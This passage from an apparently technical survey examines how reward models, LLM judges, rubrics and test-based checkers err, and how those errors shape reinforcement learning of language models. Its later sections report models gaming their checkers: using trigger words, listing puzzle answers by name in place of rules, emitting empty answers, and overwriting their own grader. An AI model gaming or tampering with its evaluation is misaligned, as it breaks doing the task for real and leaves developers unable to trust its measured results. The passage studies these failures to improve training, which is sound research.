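Here α sets how quickly quality improves at first, and β how quickly the reward model's errors eat into the improvement. The gain peaks at d = α/2β and disappears completely at twice that distance. The example below uses made-up values, α = 1 and β = 0.25:

| Answers to choose from | d | True gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 148 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

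Choosing the best-scoring of 60,000 answers would then give a worse result than choosing from ten. Gao and colleagues found the formula using up to 1,000 answers, then used it to correctly predict results for up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning they replaced βd with β ln d, which gives a more gradual decline.

Simple random error cannot explain the fall. Suppose the reward model's score were the true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance as the true quality. Half of any increase in the score would then be real, and more optimisation would never make the answers worse. The fall therefore requires a different kind of error, such as overrating certain unusual answers that optimisation can find.

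Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models and more comparisons improved the true score, but that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Penalising the language model for moving away from its starting point had the same effect as stopping early, though they warn that this could depend on their settings. Because a model supplied the true scores, their experiment can't show where the true score would peak with human raters.

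Some newer methods train a language model directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model, but they have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits these methods, with GPT-4's preferences as the measure of quality. Correcting for answer length did not prevent the decline in quality.

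Collecting more comparisons helps little. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, treated the scores of a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the true scores and trained smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gain grew roughly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons increases √(log M) by only 40%. The fit was close (R² = 0.992 for the smallest reward model), though growth with log M fitted that model almost as well (0.990). The pattern held when random noise reversed about a third of the preference labels.

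Aouad and colleagues also derived an upper limit on the gain:

gain ≤ σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

K is the permitted KL divergence, σ is the spread in quality among answers, and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms in the brackets sets the limit. A developer with few comparisons therefore gains nothing from optimising much harder, and should let K grow only with the logarithm of the data. Aouad and colleagues also cite work in which combining several reward models, or scoring uncertain answers cautiously, reduced over-optimisation. Like Gao and colleagues, they used no human raters, so the exact figures may not hold when people do the rating.

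### Judges that can see the right answer

Yan and colleagues tested judges on 1,000 questions, each with one right and one wrong attempt. At least two people had checked every attempt. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was correct 95.9% of the time and GPT-4o-mini 92.9%. Math-Verify, the rule-based library from the section on answer keys, was correct only 67.0% of the time, because many of the questions had multiple-choice or text answers.

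Without the reference answer, the accuracy of Qwen3-32B as a judge fell from 95.8% to 78.9%, and most other judges lost 5 to 19 percentage points. Reward models, which also worked without a reference, picked the better of the two attempts at most 78% of the time.

Disputed cases are much harder to judge, even with a reference answer. For a second test, Yan and colleagues chose 1,000 attempts on which five strong judges had split three to two. The best accuracy was 87.9%, and GPT-4o-mini fell to 72.3%. Since 709 of the 1,000 attempts were wrong, a checker that rejected everything would have scored 70.9%.

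They also used several judges to train a small model on mathematics. Because the main test contained equal numbers of right and wrong attempts, Youden's index (J) is twice the accuracy minus one:

| Judge | Accuracy | J | Effect as a training reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 94.8% | 0.90 | Significant gains |
| Qwen3-4B | 92.0% | 0.84 | Significant gains |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 81.1% | 0.62 | Less benefit, possibly harm |
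| Llama-3.2-3B | 61.0% | 0.22 | Less benefit, possibly harm |

Yan and colleagues warn that weak judges may make a model worse. The experiment included too few judges to establish a minimum safe accuracy, and judges with the same accuracy can make different kinds of errors.

Li and colleagues found that judges trained specially for checking were the most accurate, with a best score of 96.5% in chemistry, but tended to miss correct answers written in unusual ways. General models recognised more of these answers but also accepted more wrong ones. Gupta and Joshi report that one judge on MATH-500 had a false positive rate of 33.6% and a false negative rate of 16.2%, so its J (1 minus both rates) was only 0.50. A mathematical reward model in another study accepted 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones. Some judges accept answers that are empty or have no real content.

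### Rubrics and the judges that apply them

The main argument for rubrics is that they extend reinforcement learning to questions without a single right answer. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal et al., 2025) and *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models for Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan et al., 2025) both took this approach. A developer can also read and correct a rubric's criteria, whereas a reward model's standard is hidden in its weights.

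Mahmoud and colleagues tested how well judges apply rubrics. They compared several candidates with the majority vote of three leading models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, on 1,000 medical and 1,000 science prompts:

| Judge | Field | Agrees with the panel | Wrongly credits | Wrongly refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 5.5% | 2.4% |
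| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Medicine | 61.9% | 37.1% | 1.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Science | 67.5% | 31.0% | 1.5% |

The last two columns are shares of all verdicts. The false positive rates are higher because they count only the criteria that an answer failed to meet. All three judges give undeserved credit more often than they withhold deserved credit. Qwen3-30B-A3B was 94% accurate in Yan and colleagues' test with reference answers, so a model that does well on that test may still apply a rubric poorly.

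As training went on, a larger share of the weak judge's new credits were wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters, using either GPT-4o-mini or GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. Every 25 steps, they measured the share of the judge's newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejected. With GPT-4o-mini, the weaker judge, this share rose from 39 to 65% in medicine and from 63 to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15 and 28%, with no upward trend.

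Results on HealthBench, the medical test from the previous section, also depended on the judge. The model trained with the weak judge peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, while the model trained with the strong judge kept improving and finished at 0.316. A strong judge can therefore provide useful training on open questions, but a weak judge's reward keeps rising after the model has stopped improving.

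Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 cases in which a judge wrongly gave credit by cause. In 36% the answer met only part of a criterion, in 35% the judge credited something the answer never stated, and in 29% the answer only discussed a related topic. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions.

They also found a way to detect the problem without a panel. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how likely it would have been to write the same answers without the rubric. This likelihood rises as the model learns what the rubric asks for. In all four runs it peaked within 100 training steps of the panel's score, so a developer could use it to decide when to stop training.

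*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that this research doesn't explain what makes the judges vulnerable. It introduces a testbed that gives a judge known biases, so researchers can see how each bias affects training.

### A correct verdict on a bad rubric

Even a judge that applies every criterion correctly can reward poor answers if the rubric leaves out something important. To separate judging errors from gaps in the rubric, Mahmoud and colleagues asked their panel to compare the original medical model with the version trained using the strong judge. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they did not.

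On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. The rubrics help to explain this, because 90.2% of their weight rewarded including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a type of formatting, and only 8.6% rewarded being correct or avoiding faults. It is possible to list facts that a good answer should contain, but not every way in which an answer might be misleading.

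A better judge cannot fix this gap in requirement coverage, so the developer has to change the rubric, for example by adding penalties for false or irrelevant statements or by updating it as new faults appear in training. HealthBench has a milder form of the same imbalance, with 76% of its weight on things a response should include, so the strong judge's good result there may overstate the improvement.

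Models also judged the comparison without a rubric, and they may have marked long answers down just for their length. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each training setup only once and did not test whether different rubrics would have prevented the decline.

### Nine judges with about two votes

Using several judges would help most if they made different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested how well nine models from seven families could judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each of the 1,000 items had labels from 100 people, and the majority label counted as correct.

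The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this to a number of independent votes, where k is the number of judges and φ the average correlation:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

With a correlation of 0.391 between judges, even an unlimited number of them would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes (1/0.391). The corresponding figure for human annotators was 5.79.

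The majority vote of the nine-judge panel was right on 72.0% of items, while the best single judge got 71.8%. A majority vote of nine independent judges with the same error rates would have been right on about 94%. Giving the better judges more weight closed at most 11% of that gap. When all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, so unanimity is useful evidence but not proof.

On two other sets of items, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Panels can still be useful, because a developer may not know in advance which judge is best, and Kohli notes that earlier research found panels better than the average judge. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, where the minority answer may be defensible.

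Mahmoud and colleagues used a three-member panel as their standard. If its errors were as strongly correlated as those of Kohli's judges, the panel would provide about 1.7 independent votes.

### Better models make less obvious mistakes

A judge's error rates also depend on whose work it grades. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models judge one another's solutions without reference answers, including solutions to 2,347 mathematics problems. The judge Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of wrong solutions by the fairly weak Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B, so its false positive rate rose from 32% to 83%. Even if it had accepted every correct solution by Qwen3-32B, its J would have been only 0.17.

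Weak models often contradict themselves or make simple mistakes. A stronger model may miss one case early on and then reason consistently from there, so its solution looks sound. The judges in this study are now old, but newer judges also have to grade newer models.

Problem difficulty mostly affects false negatives. Judges often solve the problem themselves and compare the results, so they reject a correct solution when their own is wrong. According to Gupta and Joshi, judges in this study rejected 49.0% of the correct solutions to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter.

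Judges can still be very useful for grading weaker models. On one group of fairly easy problems, Gemma2-9B trailed the larger Gemma2-27B by 10.3 percentage points, but by only 2.5 points when GPT-4o filtered both models' solutions. Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-4o helped the strongest models little more than a small judge did, because both judges missed most of the errors.

This comparison used different finished models, and Gupta and Joshi note that nobody has directly measured the same decline while a single model trains. Related changes do occur during training. Gupta and Joshi cite a process reward model that lost accuracy as training went on. Huang and colleagues found that rewards from a small judge they had specially trained to check mathematics diverged from GPT-4o's after about 450 iterations, while rewards from the version without this extra training stayed close to GPT-4o's.

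### Judging research proposals

Research proposals have no reference answer, and a rubric can't easily capture whether an idea is promising. In TASTE, the test of AI safety proposals from the previous section, Baig and colleagues asked models to choose between the two proposals in each of 92 pairs. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' preferences 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for experienced researchers.

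With 92 pairs, random guessing would score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of trials. Fable 5's result is therefore weak evidence of skill, and small differences between models may be luck.

The wording of a judge's instructions can matter as much as the choice of judge. *SoundnessBench* (2026) tested whether models could identify unsound research proposals, using experts' judgments as the standard. With ordinary instructions, the open model LLaMA-3.3-70B approved every sound proposal but caught only 5.4% of the unsound ones. When told to judge harshly, it caught 55.6% of the unsound proposals and approved 74.4% of the sound ones. Its J rose from 0.05 to 0.30, which is still low for choosing which research to fund or reward.

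### Cost, latency, coverage and error

| | Reward model | Judge with a reference answer | Judge with a rubric | Process reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a verdict | Reading the answer, usually with no written reasoning | About 5 to 25 cents for a long solution at leading models' prices | About 7 cents for 26 criteria at the same prices | Reading the solution and scoring every step |
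| Cost of building the checker | Thousands of comparisons, with slowly diminishing returns | A correct answer to each question | A list of criteria for each prompt | Labels for individual steps |
| Latency | Short, because it writes little or nothing | Under a second to about 40 seconds at 100 tokens per second | About ten seconds at the same speed | Grows with the length of the solution |
| Task coverage | Anything that raters can compare | Questions with a known answer, in any notation | Open questions for which somebody can list criteria | Problems with steps that people can label |
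| Requirement coverage | Whatever influenced the raters | Usually only the final answer | The listed criteria, which include few faults to avoid | Each step, though wording can count more than logic |
| False positives | Unusual answers that optimisation finds | Few in clear cases, more in disputed ones | 15–28% of new credits with a strong judge in training, up to 75% with a weak one | Faulty steps in convincing wording |
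| False negatives | 39% of right answers for one mathematical reward model | Right answers in unusual forms, especially with specially trained judges | Between 1 and 7% of all verdicts in Mahmoud and colleagues' test | Sound steps in unfamiliar wording |

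## What wrong verdicts do to training

All the checkers described so far make mistakes, and a model trained on their verdicts learns partly from those mistakes. The harm depends less on the number of mistakes than on whether the model can learn to cause them. Random errors mostly slow training, but a false positive that the model can produce at will may stop its progress or leave it worse than when it started.

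### How random errors weaken the signal

Suppose a model solves a problem in 20% of its attempts. The checker errs at random, rejecting 10% of the correct attempts and accepting 20% of the wrong ones, so Youden's index (J) is 1 − 0.1 − 0.2 = 0.7.

Of 100 attempts, 20 are correct, and the checker accepts 18 of them. It also accepts 16 of the 80 wrong ones. Only 18 of the 34 rewarded attempts are right, or 53%. The model can still learn from these verdicts, because GRPO compares each attempt with the average for the same problem. A correct attempt earns 0.9 on average and a wrong one 0.2, so correct attempts still come out ahead:

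| | Perfect checker | Checker with J = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| Standard deviation | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Average advantage of a correct attempt | +2.00 | +1.18 |
| Average advantage of a wrong attempt | −0.50 | −0.30 |
| Gap between them | 2.50 | 1.48 |

Rad and colleagues derived the general rule. Write FN and FP for the two error rates, q for the average reward and σ for the standard deviation. The average advantage of a correct attempt is (1 − FN − q)/σ, and that of a wrong attempt is (FP − q)/σ. Subtracting one from the other removes q:

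gap = (1 − FN − FP)/σ = J/σ

If J is above zero, training makes correct attempts more likely. At zero, correct and wrong attempts receive the same average reward, so the model drifts without improving. Below zero, wrong attempts receive a higher average reward, so the model gets worse.

In the example, the gap shrinks by 41%, although J is only 30% below its maximum, because the false positives also spread the rewards more widely and GRPO divides by that spread. Gupta and Joshi note that the signal is multiplied by exactly J only in versions of the algorithm that leave out this division.

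### Slower learning, same destination?

Rad and colleagues then worked out how the share of wrong attempts, w, changes during training. In the simplest case, with one kind of right answer and one kind of wrong answer, the change per step is

change in w = −η × (J/σ) × [w(1 − w)]²

where η is the learning rate. The factor w(1 − w) appears twice. A model learns little from a problem on which nearly all its attempts have the same result, and a probability close to 0 or 1 is also hard to move. If w is exactly 1, nothing changes, because training can't reinforce a correct answer that the model never produces.

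As long as J is positive, w keeps falling towards zero, which is the basis for the claim that random errors affect the speed of learning but not its final result. Rad and colleagues roughly estimate that training with a checker whose J is 0.5 takes about twice as many steps as training with a perfect one.

The delay can be much longer near the end of training. Without false negatives, a rare mistake by a good model gets a large negative advantage because most other attempts are accepted. If the checker also rejects some correct attempts, the negative advantage for real mistakes is smaller. The formula then implies that cutting the remaining errors tenfold takes about ten times as many steps, compared with about three times as many without false negatives.

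To test the theory, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on 10,239 Python problems. They treated the test results as correct and flipped some of them at random. The model initially solved about 12.8% of a separate set of problems at the first try. After 1,410 steps, the averages over five runs were:

| J | False positive rate | False negative rate | Problems solved |
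|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

Learning changed direction at J = 0, as predicted. With the same error rates as the example above, the model improved by 5.8 points instead of 8.0. But the runs were too short to show whether the noisy ones would have caught up.

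False positives did more damage than false negatives at the same J of 0.3. The formula helps to explain why. At the model's starting accuracy and with large groups, the gap in advantage is about 1.56 with only false negatives and 0.68 with only false positives, because false positives add more spread to the rewards. In the experiment's groups of eight, the gaps are about 0.75 and 0.60, since a checker with only false negatives accepts so few answers that it often rejects a whole group.

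The theory also has an exception when training includes the usual penalty for moving away from the reference copy. The model then settles where the penalty balances the push from the rewards. A smaller J weakens that push, so the model settles at a lower accuracy, and more training steps don't help. Rad and colleagues left this penalty out of their experiment.

### Two tests with random errors

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained the larger Qwen3 8B on MBPP, the short Python problems mentioned earlier. In their main experiment, they sometimes reversed every test result for all attempts at a problem. The reward was the share of tests passed, with a small penalty for a missing code block.

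Training with correct results reached an average reward of 0.890 late in the run. When the results were reversed for 5 to 20% of groups, the average stayed within one percentage point of that, and with 30% reversed it was two points lower. At 40%, performance fell substantially.

These averages are very uncertain. At 20% noise, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. The interval covers only the variation between training runs on the same 90 test problems, so the result on new problems is even less certain.

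Reversing a whole group is also a fairly mild error. It changes the sign of every advantage in the group but not the size. If this happens to one group in five, four groups push the model in the right direction for every one that pushes it in the wrong direction, so the average push is 1 − 2 × 0.2 = 60% of its usual strength.

Errors that affect attempts individually can change their ranking within a group. With 10% noise of this kind, the final reward was 0.863, compared with 0.883 when 10% of groups were reversed as a whole. Reversing individual test results gave 0.852. The 0.863 and 0.852 figures each come from only two runs.

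Gupta and Joshi cite the study as advising developers to put precision first, which would mean worrying more about false positives than false negatives. The study's revised version does not support that advice. Its experiment with unequal error rates can't show which error does more harm, because swapping the false positive and false negative rates leaves the advantages of ordinary groups statistically unchanged.

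Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with language models that predicted whether each test would pass. With a judge of 30 billion parameters, the trained model's best reward was 0.871, compared with 0.900 for real tests. With a judge of 4 billion parameters, the reward peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, while the scores the judge gave kept rising. Both judges recognised more than 90% of passing results, but a larger share of the smaller one's pass predictions were wrong. There was only one run per judge, and the two differed in many ways, so these results don't establish how accurate a judge must be.

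Mitsuhashi, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether more computation can make up for a bad checker. Their paper, *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, was presented at a workshop of the machine learning conference ICML. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on school mathematics problems, varying both error rates from 0 to 50% and giving the models 8, 16 or 32 attempts per problem.

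More attempts helped, but the gap between good and bad checkers remained. A formula fitted to the larger model's results predicts a loss of about 18 points when both error rates are 40%. Going from 8 to 32 attempts recovers only about 7 of those points.

In another experiment, however, the larger model did better with 64 attempts per problem and 30% checker errors than with 4 attempts and a perfect checker. Extra computing can therefore outperform a better checker if the run with the better checker is small enough. The lasting gap is also compatible with the theory, because this study used the penalty that makes final accuracy depend on J and varied the number of attempts per problem, whereas the theory concerns the number of training steps.

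Mitsuhashi and colleagues conclude that false negatives are more harmful than false positives, whereas Rad and colleagues observed the opposite. Mitsuhashi and colleagues' own formula gives their conclusion little support. It predicts that false negatives alone, at a rate of 27%, would raise the larger model's accuracy by about 8 points, and false positives alone, at 30%, by about 9. Each setting was run only once, so neither prediction is convincing.

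Some models tolerate much less noise than others. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment that reversed the rewards for a fixed share of questions. Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on competition mathematics with rewards reversed for 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% with none reversed. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, although J was still 0.4. A positive J therefore doesn't guarantee that a real training run will succeed.

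### Wrong answers that the model already believes

Errors in an answer key stay the same every time the model sees the problem. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B using answer keys made from its own earlier mistakes.

An earlier study found that a model trained on the same supposedly wrong answer keys came within 5 points of one trained on correct keys. Zhu and Kang checked the supposedly wrong keys with stronger models and by hand, and found that 16.4% were right. For example, some problems had several valid answers, but the original key listed only one. After removing the problems whose keys were right, they had 12,769 with wrong keys.

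The model trained on this corrected set scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than one trained on correct keys, and 8.5 and 10.0 points lower on two other sets of competition problems. The average loss grew with the share of wrong keys, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%. Training beyond three passes through the data brought no improvement, so the wrong keys did more than slow learning.

This is partly because J can vary widely between problems. When a problem's answer key is wrong, the checker rejects every correct attempt, so the false negative rate is 100%. If 40% of the wrong attempts match the key, the false positive rate is 40% and J is 1 − 1 − 0.4 = −0.4. A developer who averages over thousands of problems may see a J well above zero even though training makes the model worse on the problems with wrong keys.

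The model also matches these keys easily because they contain mistakes it tends to make. Its average reward was 149% higher with the wrong keys than with correct ones. It became more confident in its existing habits and wrote shorter solutions. When it had several tries at each problem, it solved fewer problems than before training.

Changing the algorithm hardly helped. Zhu and Kang tried five alternatives to standard GRPO with half the keys wrong, and all scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below GRPO with correct keys. One of the five was designed to correct for noise and was given the true error rate.

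They found similar losses when people had made the mistakes. They corrected the faulty answers in the sample of 600 database questions mentioned earlier, then trained five models on the original and corrected versions. The models scored between 5.7 and 12.1 points lower when trained on the original version.

These results are compatible with those of Plesner and colleagues. Randomly reversed verdicts tend to cancel out over many attempts, but a wrong answer key pushes the model towards the same wrong answer every time.

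### Delay, plateau or collapse

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero et al., 2026) compares random errors with systematic ones, which depend on the content of the answer. The researchers trained OLMo3-7B and a small Qwen3 model on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program computed the right answer to every sum, so they could add specific faults to the checker and still measure each model's true accuracy.

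| Fault in the checker | Effect on the model's true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random errors at rates of 20 or 50% | Mostly a delay |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common mathematical format | Delay |
| Rejects correct answers written in English | Longer delay |
| Accepts answers that are close to the right one | Plateau |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Plateau, at 64.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Collapse, to 0.6% |

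Gupta and Joshi report a final accuracy of 85.6% with a perfect checker. They report that OLMo's accuracy also ended lower when the checker randomly rejected half of the model's correct answers.

The models could learn to avoid the false negatives. When the checker rejected English, Qwen began answering in Chinese, and OLMo repeated English words in a way that confused the program that identified the language. Both could then earn rewards for correct sums again, so they kept improving. If a checker rejects every answer in a subject, a model can't avoid the false negatives, because no change to its answers on that subject would earn a reward.

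False positives created the opposite incentive, to produce wrong answers that the checker accepts. Suppose the checker accepts any answer containing a trigger word, and 1% of wrong answers contain it at first. If there are no other errors, the false positive rate is 1% and J is 0.99. Training makes the word more common because it always earns a reward. Once every answer contains it, the false positive rate is 100% and J is zero. All attempts at a problem then earn the same reward, so GRPO gives no signal. When the checker accepted approximate answers, almost every attempt earned a reward by about step 50, and progress stopped.

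The two trigger words had different effects because the model answered differently with each. With "Certainly", it added the word and then did the sum properly. With "python", it wrote something that looked like a program and made up the output, so training with that trigger reinforced a way of answering that produced wrong results.

Egashira and colleagues measure this with the conditional advantage. They calculate each attempt's advantage from the verdicts a perfect checker would give, then average it over the attempts that contain the trigger. For example, if two of eight attempts in a group are correct, the true advantages are +1.73 for a correct attempt and −0.58 for a wrong one. If the trigger appears in one correct and one wrong attempt, its conditional advantage is (1.73 − 0.58)/2 = +0.58. If it appears only in wrong attempts, its conditional advantage is −0.58.

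Frequent triggers with a negative value tended to cause collapse, while those with a positive value led to a plateau. Rare triggers with a negative value usually faded before doing harm, but those with a positive value could still spread because the model learned them along with correct behaviour.

A low initial error rate did little to protect training. In one test, the checker accepted approximate answers only if they were too high, or only if they were too low. This halved the range of wrong answers it accepted, yet the models did worse than when it accepted errors on both sides. The probable reason is that the one-sided rewards pushed the models in one direction. A developer choosing between the two checkers by their initial J would have picked the one-sided checker, even though it led to worse models.

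### Gaps that models exploit and gaps they leave alone

Systematic false positives don't always lead to a plateau. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment comparing MBPP's original tests with a stricter set. The wrong programs that the original tests let through raised the training reward by 8.4 points. Accuracy on separate problems differed by only 0.2 points, and the amount of wrongly rewarded code did not grow over 800 steps.

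A likely reason is that the gaps had little in common. One problem's tests might omit an empty list and another's a negative number, so a model can't pass them all with one trick, as it can with a magic word. The experiment is reassuring about ordinary gaps in simple tests, but much less so about a flaw that a model can exploit on every task.

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, found a flaw of the second kind in a checker for logic puzzles. Each puzzle describes several trains, some going east and some west, and asks for a rule that separates them. A good answer might be that a train goes east if it has a red car. The checker tested only whether the rule gave the right direction for each train in the puzzle, so a model could pass by listing the eastbound trains by name, without finding any pattern.

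Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, one with this checker and the other with a checker that renamed all the trains before applying the rule. With the second checker, a list of names would fail, but a rule about red cars would still work.

For about 250 steps, both checkers gave the first copy similar scores. Then its score from the flawed checker kept rising while its score from the stricter one levelled off. By step 500, the gap was about 3.5 points on a 10-point scale. The second copy showed almost no gap. Since only the checker differed, this is strong evidence that the flaw caused the cheating, although each setup was run only once.

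The same trick turned up in finished models. OpenAI's GPT-5 nano used it on 184 of the 250 hardest puzzles. GPT-5 mini never used it at low reasoning effort, but used it 32 times at medium effort and more than 80 times at high effort. Some answers were lists disguised as general rules. The researchers didn't find the trick in models they believed had been trained without verifiable rewards, such as GPT-4o. OpenAI hasn't published the details of its training, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment with two copies.

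More training can also make a model start cheating. OLMo-3 32B never used the trick, but OLMo-3.1 32B, which was trained longer with reinforcement learning, used it 13 times in 1,000 puzzles.

### When cheating takes over

Model judges have produced some of the most extreme failures. In one training run that Gupta and Joshi describe, the judge tended to approve answers that opened with a stock phrase, and eventually 94% of the model's outputs consisted of "Thought Process:" and nothing useful. In another experiment, five of ten runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly because the judge accepted empty answers and the model converged on them within about 170 steps.

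How soon a model finds such a flaw depends partly on how close the flaw is to the model's normal behaviour. Researchers planted eight biases in judges, and models exploited six of them after 68 to 478 steps but never found the other two. A short trial run could therefore miss a flaw that ruins a longer run.

A model with access to its own grader can cheat more directly. In one experiment, Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, could overwrite the program that evaluated its code. Its first efforts to cheat failed and became rarer, but later ones worked. By the end, it tampered with the grader in 99.9% of its attempts and solved only 1.2% of the problems. Cheating returned most readily when the model had few chances to earn reward honestly, which is a reason not to train on problems that are far too hard.

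Models can also learn to cheat from examples. In another study, six models were first trained on a set of solutions, only 1.2% of which contained cheating. Two of them began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their real performance collapsed. Without those examples, two of eight models also learned to cheat, but their real performance stalled rather than collapsing. The study had too few models to compare the rates of cheating, but its results show that filtering out most of the bad examples may not be enough.

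### Why did random rewards help Qwen?

One result seems to contradict the theory. In 2025, researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards unrelated to its answers. J was zero, so the model should have drifted, but its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models trained this way improved little or got worse. Qwen's gains also largely disappeared on the 2025 AIME competition, which took place after Qwen2.5-Math's release.

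The researchers who found the effect think that training brought out a useful habit. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* quotes their hypothesis that Qwen had already learned to write code to help with mathematical reasoning, which other models do less effectively. In the "python" experiment, by contrast, writing code went along with made-up results.

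Random rewards could strengthen this habit through the cap on each update. If the cap is 20%, a token with a probability of 1% can gain from an update only until it reaches 1.2%. The cap never limits a token with a probability of 90%, because it would apply only at 108%. The cap therefore holds back unlikely tokens more than likely ones, so the model may do more of what it already does.

A competing explanation is that Qwen had seen the test problems before. When researchers showed Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it reproduced the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On new problems that the model could not have memorised, only correct rewards produced steady gains. Training with random rewards might therefore have helped Qwen recall answers rather than work them out.

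A third group of researchers argues that the cap's effect is too small to explain the gains and that the model's strength matters more. They also found gains in models outside the Qwen family, which Qwen's memorization of one test can't easily explain.

Qwen2.5-Math had already been trained on an extra trillion tokens of mathematical text. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), researchers gave a Llama model more mathematical text before reinforcement learning, and it then responded to reinforcement learning much as Qwen did. This suggests that the difference between the models comes from what they had already learned, but it doesn't show whether that was general skill or memorised problems.

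The contamination evidence seems strongest for MATH-500, because the model could complete more than half of the problems and the gains shrank on newer ones. But it can't explain improvements in other models. Gupta and Joshi consider the question open, since the studies used different prompts, models and caps. To avoid being misled, a developer can train a second copy with random rewards and test both copies on problems newer than the model. If both improve equally, the gain can't be credited to the checker.

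### Mostly Qwen, mostly mathematics

The same caution applies to much of the research in this section. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model. Most of the tasks were mathematical, and the models rarely had more than 32 billion parameters. Several central results each come from a single run. Any study that tested Qwen2.5-Math on MATH-500, as part of Zhu and Kang's did, may have measured memorization as well as reasoning.

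Their database experiment is a partial exception, with models of up to 685 billion parameters, but it used only 600 training problems. The arithmetic experiments isolate causes better because the researchers controlled every error. Real checkers have several faults at once, and nobody knows in advance which ones a model will learn to exploit.

Developers now train models to work for hours on large software projects, where a model has far more ways to influence its own grade. As of September 2026, Gupta and Joshi had found audits of the checkers for such work but no studies of how the checkers' errors affect training.

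## What cost, delay and missing coverage do to training

An error-free checker can still be useless for training if its verdicts cost too much or arrive too late. Even when verdicts are fast and cheap, a model learns little from them if it nearly always fails. Training also requires people to build tasks that a model can attempt thousands of times, and few such tasks exist for most kinds of work.

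### The budget for one update

Suppose a developer updates a model on 1,000 problems at a time, with eight attempts at each. Every update then needs 8,000 verdicts. The table below compares four ways to get them, on these assumptions:

- An answer check takes a millisecond on one processor core.
- A test run takes two minutes, on 1,000 machines that cost 20 cents an hour each.
- A human review takes ten minutes at $50 an hour, with 200 reviewers working at once.
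- A real-world outcome, such as whether a business plan makes a profit, takes six months.

| Checker | Work per update | Cost per update | Wait per update | Wait over 1,000 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer check | 8 core-seconds | Almost nothing | 8 seconds | 2.2 hours |
| Test run | 267 machine-hours | About $53 | 16 minutes | 11 days |
| Human review | 1,333 hours | About $67,000 | 6.7 hours | Over three years of working days |
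| Real-world outcome | Depends on the task | Depends on the task | 6 months | 500 years |

Adding machines or people shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the bill. With 8,000 reviewers, the wait for each update would be only ten minutes, but 1,000 updates would still cost $67 million. Spending more can't shorten the six-month wait for a business plan's results. The developer could start thousands of plans at once, but couldn't train the model on their results until the six months were over.

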